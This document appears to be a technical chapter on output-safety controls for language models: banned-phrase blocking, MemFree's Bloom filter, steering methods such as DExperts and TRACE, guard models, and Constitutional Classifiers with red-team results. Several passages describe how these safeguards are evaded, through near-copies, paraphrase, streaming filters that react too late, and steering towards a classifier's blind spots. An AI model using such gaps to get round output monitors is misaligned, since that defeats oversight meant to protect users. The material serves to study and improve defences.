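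Some researchers instead train the model to decide when to backtrack. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), a model can produce a special reset token after an unsafe start and then begin its answer again. The discarded text stays in the context during the second attempt, which may help the model avoid the same mistake, and the program deletes it before the user sees the answer. The model can reset only once per answer, but the second attempts were almost always safe. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) lets the model choose how many of its latest tokens to delete. Such a model could remove all of "you idiot" without a list of banned phrases, but it relies on its training and can make mistakes, whereas a program that checks a list catches every exact match.

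### Blocking copied passages

A list of banned phrases can also be enormous. *MemFree decoding*, which Ippolito and colleagues developed in 2022 to stop a model from reproducing memorised text, uses a list of passages from the training data. Before the program accepts a token, it checks whether that token and the nine before it form a 10-token passage on the list. If they do, it sets the token's probability to zero and picks another, so it never has to go back.

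The model in their tests was trained on the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text, which is too much to search at every step. They therefore stored the passages in a *Bloom filter*, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a passage, the program runs it through several *hash functions*, formulas that each turn the passage into a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a passage, it calculates the same positions and checks their bits. If any bit is 0, the passage was never added. If all are 1, it probably was, but other passages may have set the same bits by chance.

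The errors therefore go only one way. A Bloom filter never misses a passage that is in it, but it sometimes raises a false alarm about one that isn't. For $N$ passages and a false-alarm rate of $f$, the number of bits needed is

$$m = \frac{-N \ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

A false-positive rate of 1%, which Ippolito and colleagues used, takes about 9.6 bits per passage, whatever its length. A rate of 0.1% takes 50% more space. Even at 1%, about 40% of 50-token texts would have at least one token changed unnecessarily. This usually does little harm, since the model's next choice is often nearly as good.

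Ippolito and colleagues stored only passages that occur at least ten times in the Pile, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. This filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for a filter containing all passages. A single processor core could look up 10,000 passages in about 50 milliseconds, so the checks hardly slow the model down.

They then gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion weights, the beginnings of passages from the Pile, its training data. The model reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations word for word without the filter, and only 4 with it. The filter did not include those 4 because each occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile.

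The filter also blocks text that nobody would object to. It contained the name of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, and 89% of the reference summaries in a collection of American bills included at least one blocked passage. The problem was worse in languages other than English because GPT-Neo breaks their words into more tokens, so a 10-token passage may be only a word or two. In one set of Russian texts, the filter would have blocked 43% of all passages.

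### Exact copies and close copies

When the filter blocks one token in a memorised passage, the nine tokens before it stay in place. The next nine checks find no match, because every 10-token passage that includes the replacement token is new. A model can therefore follow the original closely by changing one token in ten. Most of the 50-token texts in the experiment needed fewer than five changes.

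GPT-Neo often got around the MemFree filter without being prompted to. It misspelt a word, changed the punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" for "and", and then continued with the original text. MemFree made the output less similar to the training data on average, but some of it remained so close that a reader would call it a copy. Many of these close copies were lists of numbers, so the filter may be a poor way to protect phone numbers.

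Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) got similar results with a newer model in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two collections of news articles. MemFree cut the longest match with an original from 542 characters to 73 in one collection and from 314 to 164 in the other. But most of the text was still the same as the original, and MemFree left stray spaces and damaged words in it.

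Zhang and colleagues' own method uses a Bloom filter to find copied passages in the finished answer and has a language model rewrite them, several times if necessary. This reduced the longest match to 54 and 50 characters. When the program also refused to answer if a long quotation remained, no answer contained a quotation of more than 50 characters, but the average relevance score fell slightly. Unlike MemFree, which can change only the next token, the rewriter can recast a whole sentence. The guarantee covers only exact quotations, and Zhang and colleagues describe copying by paraphrase as an open problem.

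### Other words for the same meaning

MemFree and the phrase lists both block only specific strings, so a model can still express most meanings in other words. For example, "Ben, I've met sandbags with better timekeeping" is an insult, but a list of rude words would not catch it because it contains none of them.

The Taboo experiments measure how well descriptions convey meaning when some words are banned. When people wrote the descriptions and followed the rules of the game, others guessed 85% of the words. When small language models wrote them, people guessed 38% of the words if the banned words were blocked during generation, and 23% if the models were only told to avoid them. The models scored low partly because their descriptions were poor, and some had nothing to do with the word.

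Larger models are better at working around blocked words. Kamijo and colleagues blocked the most probable token at the start of every word, a far harsher restriction than any list of insults. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights still solved 93% of the mathematics problems it could solve without the block. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 16%, but the 70-billion-weight version did much better. If this holds for other content, a fixed list will control less of what models express as they improve.

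Computer code was the exception, with every model failing almost all the tasks because Python has no synonym for a keyword such as "return". A ban works best when there are few other ways to write the same thing.

### Which personal data a list can block

A phone number such as 555-0142 can't be paraphrased, and there are only a few ways to write it. If an operator knows the number, a program can ignore spaces and hyphens, convert written-out digits into numerals and compare the result with a list of blocked numbers. The program should wait for the complete number, because banning the token "555" would also block many other numbers.

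Resampling is risky for personal data. If the program goes back to the first digit after "Call Ben on", the model will probably write a different phone number, which may belong to a stranger. It is safer to stop the answer or mask the number.

MemFree offers little protection for details such as phone numbers. A filter limited to passages that occur at least ten times would not include a number that appears on only one web page. Adding every passage to the filter would block the number only if the model also repeated the surrounding words. Suppose the page has "Ben Carter, treasurer, 555-0142" and the model writes "You can reach Ben on 555-0142". The number is probably shorter than ten tokens, so every 10-token passage that contains it also includes new wording and matches nothing in the filter.

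The operator therefore needs a separate list of phone numbers, which is itself sensitive. *Data Portraits* (2023) notes that a Bloom filter partly conceals its contents because it stores only hashes of the text. It hides long passages better than phone numbers, because someone could check all ten million possible seven-digit numbers against the filter.

Phone numbers that the operator doesn't know are harder to block. A pattern can block everything that looks like a phone number, but this includes the number of the hospital switchboard. Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it. No list can cover a description such as the EDPB's example of the man in the black suit with the dog, or a conclusion about where Ben works that the model draws from his own messages.

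## Steering word probabilities away from offensive text

At each step, a steering program lowers the probability of tokens that tend to lead to offensive text, even if they are harmless in themselves, and raises the probability of the others. It does not forbid any token outright. Steering acts earlier than blocking banned words, because a sentence may already be hostile by the time a banned word is blocked.

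### Bayes' rule for the next token

Suppose the writing assistant has got as far as "Ben, you're", and the operator wants the finished message to be acceptable. Let $x$ be the text so far, $v$ a possible next token and $A$ the event that the finished text is acceptable. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each token on the condition that $A$ happens:

$$p(v \mid x, A) = \frac{p(v \mid x)\, p(A \mid x, v)}{p(A \mid x)}$$

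The denominator is the same for every token, so it only rescales the results. That leaves

$$p(v \mid x, A) \propto p(v \mid x) \cdot h(x, v)$$

where $h(x, v)$ stands for $p(A \mid x, v)$, the chance that the model reaches an acceptable ending if it writes freely after $v$. The formula for correcting distorted token masks had the same form, with "valid" in place of "acceptable". Here it is for three tokens, with invented numbers:

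| Next token | Model's probability | Chance of an acceptable ending | Product | Probability after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 72% |
| such | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 13% |
| early | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 15% |

The products add up to 0.625, so without steering the message would be acceptable 62.5% of the time. No list of insults would include "such", but in this sentence it usually leads to "such an idiot". Steering cuts its probability from 40% to 13%, so the model can still write "such a help". If the model writes "such an", the program steers again, this time away from "idiot", because the chance of an acceptable ending after that word is close to zero.

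### Why the chance of an acceptable ending is hard to calculate

As with token masks, calculating $h$ exactly means adding up over every possible continuation $y$:

$$h(x, v) = \sum_y p(y \mid x, v)\, p(A \mid x, v, y)$$

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly $10^{94}$ continuations of 20 tokens, too many to check. The program could instead have the model finish the text 100 times from each candidate token and count the offensive results. That would multiply the computation for every token by thousands, and it works badly for rare faults. If "late" leads to an insult once in 1,000 texts and "early" once in 200, 100 attempts from each will often produce no insults at all.

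*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) describes most steering methods as ways to approximate this sum. Some train a classifier to estimate it, some compare two language models, and some calculate it in full on a much simpler model.

### Classifiers for unfinished text

FUDGE, a method from 2021, estimates $h$ directly. Its classifier learns from the openings of labelled texts to predict whether the whole text will have the desired property. As the language model writes, the classifier rates the text so far with each candidate token added, and FUDGE multiplies that token's probability by the rating.

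GeDi uses a small language model that has learned to write either clean or toxic text, depending on a label. The program runs it with both labels and compares the results. If the labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{clean} \mid x, v) = \frac{p(x, v \mid \text{clean})}{p(x, v \mid \text{clean}) + p(x, v \mid \text{toxic})}$$

This rates every token in the vocabulary at once. In practice, GeDi steers much more strongly than the Bayes formula would. With the recommended settings, which *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used for its comparison, it raises each token's probability of being clean to the 30th power. A token with a 99% chance of being clean keeps 74% of its weight, while one with a 90% chance keeps only 4%.

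PPLM, from 2020, adjusts the language model's internal numbers instead of rating tokens one by one. It attaches a toxicity classifier to those numbers and calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change would most reduce the classifier's estimate of toxicity. It moves the numbers in that direction, repeats this several times, and then computes the next-token distribution.

A classifier trained on online comments predicts how commenters would finish a text, but the formula requires a prediction of how this particular model would finish it, which may be quite different.

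### A clean model and a toxic model

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on online comments. One copy, the *expert*, learned from about 1.4 million comments that no reader had marked as toxic. The other, the *anti-expert*, learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half the readers had marked. Their method, DExperts, adds the difference between the two models' scores to the score of the model that is writing:

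$$\tilde p(v \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(z_v + \alpha\,(z_v^{+} - z_v^{-})\right) \propto p(v \mid x) \left(\frac{p^{+}(v \mid x)}{p^{-}(v \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the scores from the writing model, the expert and the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Liu and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$. With that setting, if the expert gives "such" a probability of 0.1 and the anti-expert gives it 0.3, the program multiplies the token's probability by $(0.1/0.3)^2$, or one ninth, before rescaling.

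The formula is related to Bayes' rule but steers more strongly. If both models had learned perfectly from the same kind of text, the ratio would be proportional to the *odds* of a clean ending, which is the chance of a clean ending divided by the chance of a toxic one. If one token has a 99% chance of a clean ending and another has a 90% chance, their odds are 99 to 1 and 9 to 1. The Bayes formula would favour the safer token by a factor of 1.1, while the odds favour it by a factor of 11, or 121 with $\alpha = 2$.

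To keep the text fluent, the program first discards every token outside the writing model's top-*p* set. Steering therefore can't introduce words that are improbable under the model, but it also can't keep a sentence inoffensive when every probable next word is rude.

The method works better with both an expert and an anti-expert than with the anti-expert alone, because both models have learned the style of online comments and subtracting one from the other cancels most of it. When Liu and colleagues used only the anti-expert, the method removed less toxicity and the text's perplexity rose from 32 to 52. They also found that about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to match GeDi, so an operator could build an anti-expert for a particular kind of abuse.

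### Looking ahead with a simpler model

Weng and colleagues' method, TRACE, makes the sum over continuations manageable by using a *hidden Markov model* instead of the language model to look ahead. This older kind of model is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the current state alone determines the probabilities of the current token and the next state. Weng and colleagues fitted a model with 4,096 states to 10 million texts written by GPT-2 Large.

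They also simplified the classifier. Each token $v$ has a weight $w(v)$ between 0 and 1, and the chance that a text is acceptable is the product of its tokens' weights. If "idiot" has a weight of 0.1 and every other word has a weight of 1, a message containing "idiot" once has a 10% chance of being acceptable.

The program can now work backwards from the end of the text. Let $B_t(z)$ be the expected product of the weights of all tokens after position $t$, given that the model is in state $z$ at that position. At the end no tokens remain, so $B$ is 1. For every earlier position,

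$$B_t(z) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \left[\sum_v p(v \mid z')\, w(v)\right] B_{t+1}(z')$$

Twenty such steps replace the sum over $10^{94}$ continuations. The results don't depend on what the language model has written, so the program calculates them once and reuses them for every text. Fitting the simple model took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, most of it spent generating the sample texts. After that, fitting the token weights for a new kind of unwanted text takes about ten seconds.

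The calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model, but that model imitates GPT-2 poorly. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "they fired the coach after just one". "Season" is a likely next word, but it would be much less likely if "coach" were replaced with "employee". The hidden Markov model predicts almost the same words in both cases. The paper's method, LTLA, therefore estimates the hidden state from GPT-2's internal numbers and uses the hidden Markov model only to look ahead. This reduced the hidden Markov model's perplexity on the next token by 60%.

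LTLA keeps the word weights, which ignore context, so "idiot" has the same weight in an insult as in a complaint that quotes one. Weng and colleagues measured how well such weights can reproduce toxicity scores and found a loss of 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural network. TRACE and LTLA are essentially word lists with graded penalties, combined with good predictions of upcoming words.

### The comparison on GPT-2

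Yidou-Weng and colleagues compare LTLA with ten other methods on GPT-2 Large, using harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They describe a fall from 0.254 to 0.015 in average or maximum toxicity, but their full table lists these figures as toxicity probabilities, based on Perspective's scores.

Many of the rows come from older papers, as Weng and colleagues explain for the nearly identical table in their paper. The version below adds each figure's publication year and the unsteered result from Liu and colleagues' original table.

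| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Figures published |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.520 | 25.5 | 2021 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.360 | 31.2 | 2021 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 | 2021 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 2021 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 | 2021 |
| FUDGE | 0.371 | 13.0 | 2022 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.044 | 14.3 | 2022 |
| No steering | 0.254 | 25.6 | 2025 |
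| DPO | 0.026 | 21.6 | 2025 |
| TRACE | 0.016 | 29.8 | 2025 |
| LTLA | 0.015 | 29.8 | 2025–26 |

In the original tests, PPLM barely changed toxicity, from 0.520 to 0.518, while training on clean text reduced it from 0.520 to 0.360. The published table has only the newer unsteered figure, 0.254, so PPLM appears to double toxicity and training on clean text appears to increase it.

The two unsteered figures most likely differ because Perspective changed. The model and the test procedure were the same, and the perplexity of the text hardly changed. Pozzobon and colleagues had already found that Perspective's later scores for this collection were much lower.

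It is fairer to compare the share of toxicity each method removed from its own starting point. DExperts removed 75% and LTLA 94%. The table gives no starting point for the 2022 PPO figure, but if unsteered GPT-2 still scored about 0.52, PPO removed 92%. LTLA's lead over reinforcement learning would then be much smaller than the threefold difference between their scores, 0.015 and 0.044. LTLA's lead over TRACE is about 10 prompts in 10,000, so the better estimate of the hidden state made hardly any difference to toxicity on this test.

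Text from PPO and FUDGE has lower perplexity than GPT-2's normal output, meaning it is more predictable, and Weng and colleagues regard this as a sign of repetition. DPO reduced the variety of two-word sequences from 0.87 to 0.76, while LTLA kept it at 0.85. In texts of 1,000 tokens, LTLA reduced the average highest toxicity score from 0.369 to 0.156 without raising perplexity.

Human raters found a smaller improvement than Perspective measured. Liu and colleagues showed raters pairs of GPT-2 continuations, one generated with DExperts and one without. The raters judged the steered text less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than the unsteered text. The two results are compatible because most continuations of harmless prompts are harmless, so most pairs have no difference to find, whereas the toxicity probability is based on the most toxic of 25 continuations.

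### Tests on newer models

DExperts has done less well in tests by other researchers. Shao and colleagues used it as a baseline for their rewriting method, with prompts about social groups, and measured toxicity with Detoxify. DExperts reduced the toxicity probability from 0.59 to 0.45 for LLaMA2-7B and from 0.79 to 0.60 for OPT-6.7B. For Falcon-7B, it reduced the probability from 0.59 to 0.29, but perplexity rose from 10.7 to 28.2.

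Saglam and Kalogerias reran every method and scored the outputs with the same version of Perspective, which avoids the problem in the GPT-2 table. They used the "challenging" prompts, a temperature of 0.1 and three attempts per prompt. On GPT-2 Large, DExperts reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation only from 64% to 56%. The low temperature probably explains part of why the reduction was so small, because it leaves few alternatives to steer towards.

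They also tested RAD, in which a reward model rates possible continuations and a number $\beta$ sets how strongly the ratings affect the token probabilities. These are the results for Llama 3.1-8B:

| Strength ($\beta$) | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 61.7% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 40.4% | 3.7 |
| 50 | 14.1% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 6.9% | 6.1 |
| 300 | 2.2% | 17.0 |
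| 500 | 1.0% | 30.0 |

Removing the first third of the toxicity barely reduces fluency, but cutting the share of prompts that give a toxic result from 6.9% to 1.0% makes the text five times as hard to predict.

RAD was also less effective at ordinary levels of randomness. With Qwen3-4B, a strength of 100 reduced the share of prompts that led to toxic text from 30% to 5% at a temperature of 0.1, but only from 64% to 49% at a temperature of 1. The test at a temperature of 1 allowed 25 attempts per prompt, which raises both of its figures.

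None of these models had been through safety training, so the results are weak evidence of how a finished chatbot would behave. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also tested chat models in *DSCD*. Their method needs no second language model because it compares layers within one model. Applying the model's final output step to any layer's internal numbers gives a next-token distribution for that layer.

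DSCD looks for a "toxic layer", where the internal numbers for a safe and an unsafe answer differ most. The "safety layer" is the one whose next-token distribution differs most from the toxic layer's, and the "hallucination layer" is the one that differs most from the final layer. With $q_T$, $q_S$, $q_H$ and $q_E$ as the distributions from the toxic, safety, hallucination and final layers, the new score of a token is

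$$\log \frac{q_E(v)}{q_H(v) - q_S(v) + q_T(v)}$$

The program considers only tokens to which the final layer gives a reasonably high probability. The denominator can be negative for some tokens, which leaves the logarithm undefined, so these tokens need an extra rule. The labels are also overstated, since a layer that differs from the toxic layer is not necessarily safe, and Yang and colleagues' work on DPO suggests that toxicity is spread thinly across the whole network.

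Dong and colleagues measured the share of safe answers to prompts designed to draw out harmful ones. DSCD raised it from 42% to 58% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and from 36% to 51% for a version of Llama 2 without safety training. Supervised fine-tuning raised the Llama model's share to 72% but lowered its fluency score from 6.9 to 4.3, while DSCD lowered it only to 6.4. DSCD was more useful alongside fine-tuning than in place of it, since using both raised the share of safe answers to about 75% on both models.

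### Choosing the best of several answers

A program can avoid estimating $h$ by having the model write several complete texts and keeping the one that a classifier scores as least toxic. If the program instead keeps drawing complete texts until the classifier accepts one, the accepted texts follow exactly the distribution in the Bayes formula, with that classifier defining "acceptable". In the example about Ben, where 62.5% of the messages are acceptable, this takes 1.6 attempts on average.

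Suppose instead that 10% of a model's answers are offensive and the classifier is perfect. The chance that four independent answers are all offensive is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. But if a prompt provokes offensive answers 90% of the time, all four will be offensive in 66% of cases.

A classifier's mistakes limit the method much sooner. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are offensive, and the classifier gives a fifth of those the same low score as the acceptable ones. The low-scoring answers then consist of the 90% that are acceptable and 2% that are offensive. However many answers the model writes, about 2.2% of the chosen ones (0.02 divided by 0.92) will be offensive.

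Shao and colleagues used this kind of selection when they rewrote hateful statements for training. They scored each version $y$ of an original text $a$ by

$$\lambda\,(1 - \text{toxicity}(y)) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{similarity}(a, y)$$

with $\lambda$ = 0.5. Choosing from three versions instead of taking the only one raised the average similarity from 0.847 to 0.869. But GPT2-XL became slightly more toxic after training on the chosen texts, with a toxicity probability of 0.28 instead of 0.26. The similarity half of the score evidently decided most choices. That experiment measured a model trained on the selected texts and not the texts themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about selection in a chatbot.

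The GPT-2 table doesn't include choosing the better of two answers, which would have been a useful comparison because it takes about as much computation as DExperts. Choosing between answers also works with closed models because it requires only the finished text, but the user has to wait until all the answers are complete before reading any of them.

### Delay and access

Liu and colleagues timed the older methods on one graphics processor. GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to generate a 20-token continuation without steering, 0.28 seconds with GeDi, and between 0.19 and 0.33 seconds with DExperts, depending on the size of the two extra models. With PPLM it took more than 25 seconds, about 270 times as long as without steering. LTLA adds only 14% to the generation time because it does most of its computation in advance.

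DExperts should add proportionally less computation when the main model is very large, because the expert and anti-expert can stay small. But all three models must use the same tokens, so an anti-expert built for GPT-2 won't work with a model that splits words differently.

Access to the model is often the harder problem, because PPLM, LTLA and DSCD need internal numbers that vendors of closed models don't provide. DExperts needs only token scores. In 2021 OpenAI's service returned the 100 most probable tokens at each step, and Liu and colleagues used these to reduce the toxicity probability of a small GPT-3 model from 0.515 to 0.111. Much of the GPT-5 series no longer returns any token probabilities, so only the vendor could steer those models this way.

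### Steering towards a classifier's mistakes

Steering pushes a model towards text that a classifier scores as harmless, including offensive text that the classifier fails to detect. These mistakes matter more as the steering gets stronger.

TRACE's token weights come from Perspective scores, and Perspective also graded its output. On the newer model Gemma-2B, TRACE had a toxicity probability of 0.02, compared with 0.06 for DPO. Weng and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to rate the texts from 1 (toxic) to 5 (harmless). TRACE scored 4.69, DPO 4.65 and the unsteered model 4.39. These ratings also show an improvement over no steering, but almost no advantage over DPO.

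Saglam and Kalogerias's method adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt. It uses Perspective's scores directly and stops as soon as an answer scores below 0.5. On GPT-2, it left 0.3% of prompts with a toxic continuation, compared with 12% for RAD at similar perplexity. The average highest Perspective score was 0.156 for their method and 0.209 for RAD, a gap of 25%. When they scored the same texts with Detoxify, the figures were 0.114 and 0.121, a gap of 6%.

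### Harm to minority dialects

Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers overestimated the toxicity of text that was written by minority writers or mentioned minority groups. When a steering program uses such a classifier, these errors change what the model writes. Suppose a harmless dialect word has a weight of 0.8 because it often appeared in comments that readers marked as toxic. A message with five such words then has an estimated 33% chance of being acceptable, so the program pushes the model towards standard English.

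In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested several ways of making models less toxic, including PPLM and GeDi. The models became worse at continuing text in African-American English and text that mentioned minority groups, because the methods had learned to avoid words that merely tended to occur in toxic comments.

The usual tests would miss this harm. If a model stops using a dialect, a biased classifier will score its output as less toxic. Average perplexity barely changes if few of the test prompts are in that dialect, and the count of different word pairs doesn't show which dialect's words have disappeared. To detect the harm, an operator would have to compare the quality of the model's writing in each dialect with and without steering, preferably by asking people who speak it. Neither the TRACE paper nor the LTLA paper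 reports such a test, although both methods may well have the same problem because they penalise individual words regardless of context.

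## Filters that detect offensive and harmful text

Most output filters need only the text, so they work with any model, whereas steering requires access to a model's token scores. They range from lists of banned words to language models that apply a written policy, and the more capable filters generally need more computation.

### Word lists

The simplest filter compares each word in an answer with a list of banned words. It takes almost no computing, and a moderator can add a new slur in seconds or see exactly why the filter flagged a message. It avoids the problem that token bans have with words split into several tokens, but it has to match only whole words, or it will flag harmless words that contain a banned one, such as the name of the English town of Scunthorpe.

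A filter based on a word list doesn't account for meaning, so it flags quoted insults and misses hostile statements made of ordinary words. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of content moderation models, gives the example of a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Adding "disabled" to the list would catch this statement, but it would also flag every message about disabled parking.

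### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of a list. People first label thousands of texts as offensive or acceptable. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers $h$, and training adjusts the network, a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ until the score

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is close to 1 for most of the offensive texts and close to 0 for most of the others. The filter flags any text that scores above a threshold. Perspective and Detoxify both work this way. The network reads the words together, so it can learn that "kill" is harmless before "the process" and alarming before a person's name.

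The training labels determine what the classifier detects. An operator who wants to allow swearing but ban threats needs a classifier that scores the two separately, or has to collect new labels and train another one.

### Guard models that apply a written policy

A guard model is a language model that judges whether a text breaks a content policy. The program puts the policy, the user's request and the answer into a prompt and asks for a verdict. It needs only the probabilities of two possible next tokens, which it turns into a score:

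$$s = \frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{unsafe}) + p(\text{safe})}$$

If the guard model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. In principle, the operator can change the policy by rewriting a paragraph, but guard models work best on the kinds of harm they were built for. ShieldGemma 9B, a Google guard model whose policy covers four kinds of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's tests, which include many other kinds.

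An ordinary chat model can also serve as a guard, but a more detailed policy doesn't always make it more accurate. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested several chat models on 1,400 requests with three prompts. The shortest asked only whether the request was harmful, the second described the job of a content moderator, and the longest added a list of 11 categories of harm. GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time with the shortest prompt, 86.1% with the second and 89.8% with the longest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% with the shortest prompt to 84.5% with either of the others. Operators therefore need to test the wording of a policy on the model that will apply it.

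Guard models also miss harm that only a specialist would recognise. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset because of its risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is asking for help misleading people about risk, but a general guard model may classify the request as harmless. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built training data for this problem in *ExpGuard*. They collected technical terms in finance, medicine and law from Wikipedia, removed those with no connection to harm, and had three people check the rest, which left 2,646 terms. GPT-4o then wrote harmful and harmless requests around each term, and other models wrote answers and refusals.

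Three language models from different companies wrote out their reasoning, then labelled each item as harmless or as one of 13 categories of harm. Choi and colleagues kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category, which removed 4.8% of the specialist items. On 2,275 test items annotated by experts, the resulting guard model beat WildGuard, a strong general guard model, by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on answers. The agreement rule makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes items that are hard to classify, and filters have to handle many such cases in use.

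### Scoring text as it streams

Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. Checking only the finished answer would delay the display, so some filters score the text after every token and stop the answer once the score exceeds a threshold.

Training such a filter is awkward because the labels apply to whole texts, while the filter has to judge a text from its beginning. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained theirs to predict the label of the full answer from every possible beginning. The loss for an answer with $T$ tokens and label $y$ is

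$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the estimated probability, after $t$ tokens, that the full answer is harmful. BCE, or *binary cross-entropy*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. $L_{\text{next}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and increasing its weight $\lambda$ keeps the classifier closer to an ordinary language model.

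Once the program has stopped an answer, a lower score later can't restart it. If the threshold is 0.7 and four successive tokens score 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, the program stops at the third token. The classifier should therefore learn to avoid brief, mistaken peaks, so during training Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score so far. The switch had to be gradual because only the highest-scoring token affects the weights under the new rule, which can make training unstable.

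A streaming filter can also react too late. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to forbidden chemistry requests and cut each one off where the filter would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.2%, the part a user would have seen was already harmful. In one of their trials, a programming error in the software around the filter let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

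### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built a system to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its training method would also work for offensive language, because it starts from written rules rather than a collection of labelled messages.

The rules, which Anthropic calls a *constitution*, list harmful kinds of content, such as buying restricted chemicals, and harmless kinds, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model not trained to refuse writes requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Programs then translate and reword the examples to add variety, and the developers mix in ordinary requests and answers collected from contractors. They fine-tune two language models on the collection, one to check the user's request and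 the other to score the answer as it streams.

For offensive language, a rule for harmful text might cover insults aimed at a person, and a rule for harmless text might cover quoting an insult to complain about it. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, including examples generated from the harmless rules improved the detection of harmful text by more than 40%, because they helped the classifier distinguish it from harmless text. When a classifier flags one kind of harmless text too often, developers can add a rule for it and retrain.

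Sharma and colleagues' first version was much too strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. They estimate that paid testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None found a single approach that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. A later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attempts to obtain forbidden chemistry information from 86% to under 5%. The system's two best-known results, the human testing and the low refusal rate, therefore come from different versions.

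### A probe that decides what to examine

Running a full classifier on every answer wastes computation when nearly all answers are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes a design that uses less computation. A probe reads internal numbers that the model already has to compute to write the answer. The paper estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

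At each token the probe takes the activations from all the model's layers, multiplies them by its weights and adds them up to get a score $z_t$. During training, the program averages this score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't cause a flag. It also gives each position $t$ a weight in the loss that depends on the averaged score $\bar z_t$:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t / \tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'} / \tau}}$$

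The weighting matters when a harmful answer begins harmlessly. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. With equal weights, the shared paragraph would count once as harmful and once as harmless, so the probe would learn to score it halfway between. The formula above gives almost no weight to positions that the probe scores as harmless, so the probe can rate the shared paragraph as harmless and raise its score only when the dangerous part begins. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, so it is penalized heavily. The number $\tau$ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores.

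If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the program sends both the request and the answer to a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The scores are logarithms of odds. A probe score of 2 (a probability of 88%) and a classifier score of −3 (5%) give a combined score of −0.25 (44%). An oversensitive probe is therefore acceptable, because its alarms only trigger a second check. Combining the scores also works better than using either alone, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

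Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. The table compares the system with three earlier designs. It counts an attack as a serious failure if the attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

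| Design | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious failures per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The new system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier and 3.5% as much as the older filters. If the older filters added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in 2025, the new system adds a little under 1%. This is a rough estimate because the models have changed.

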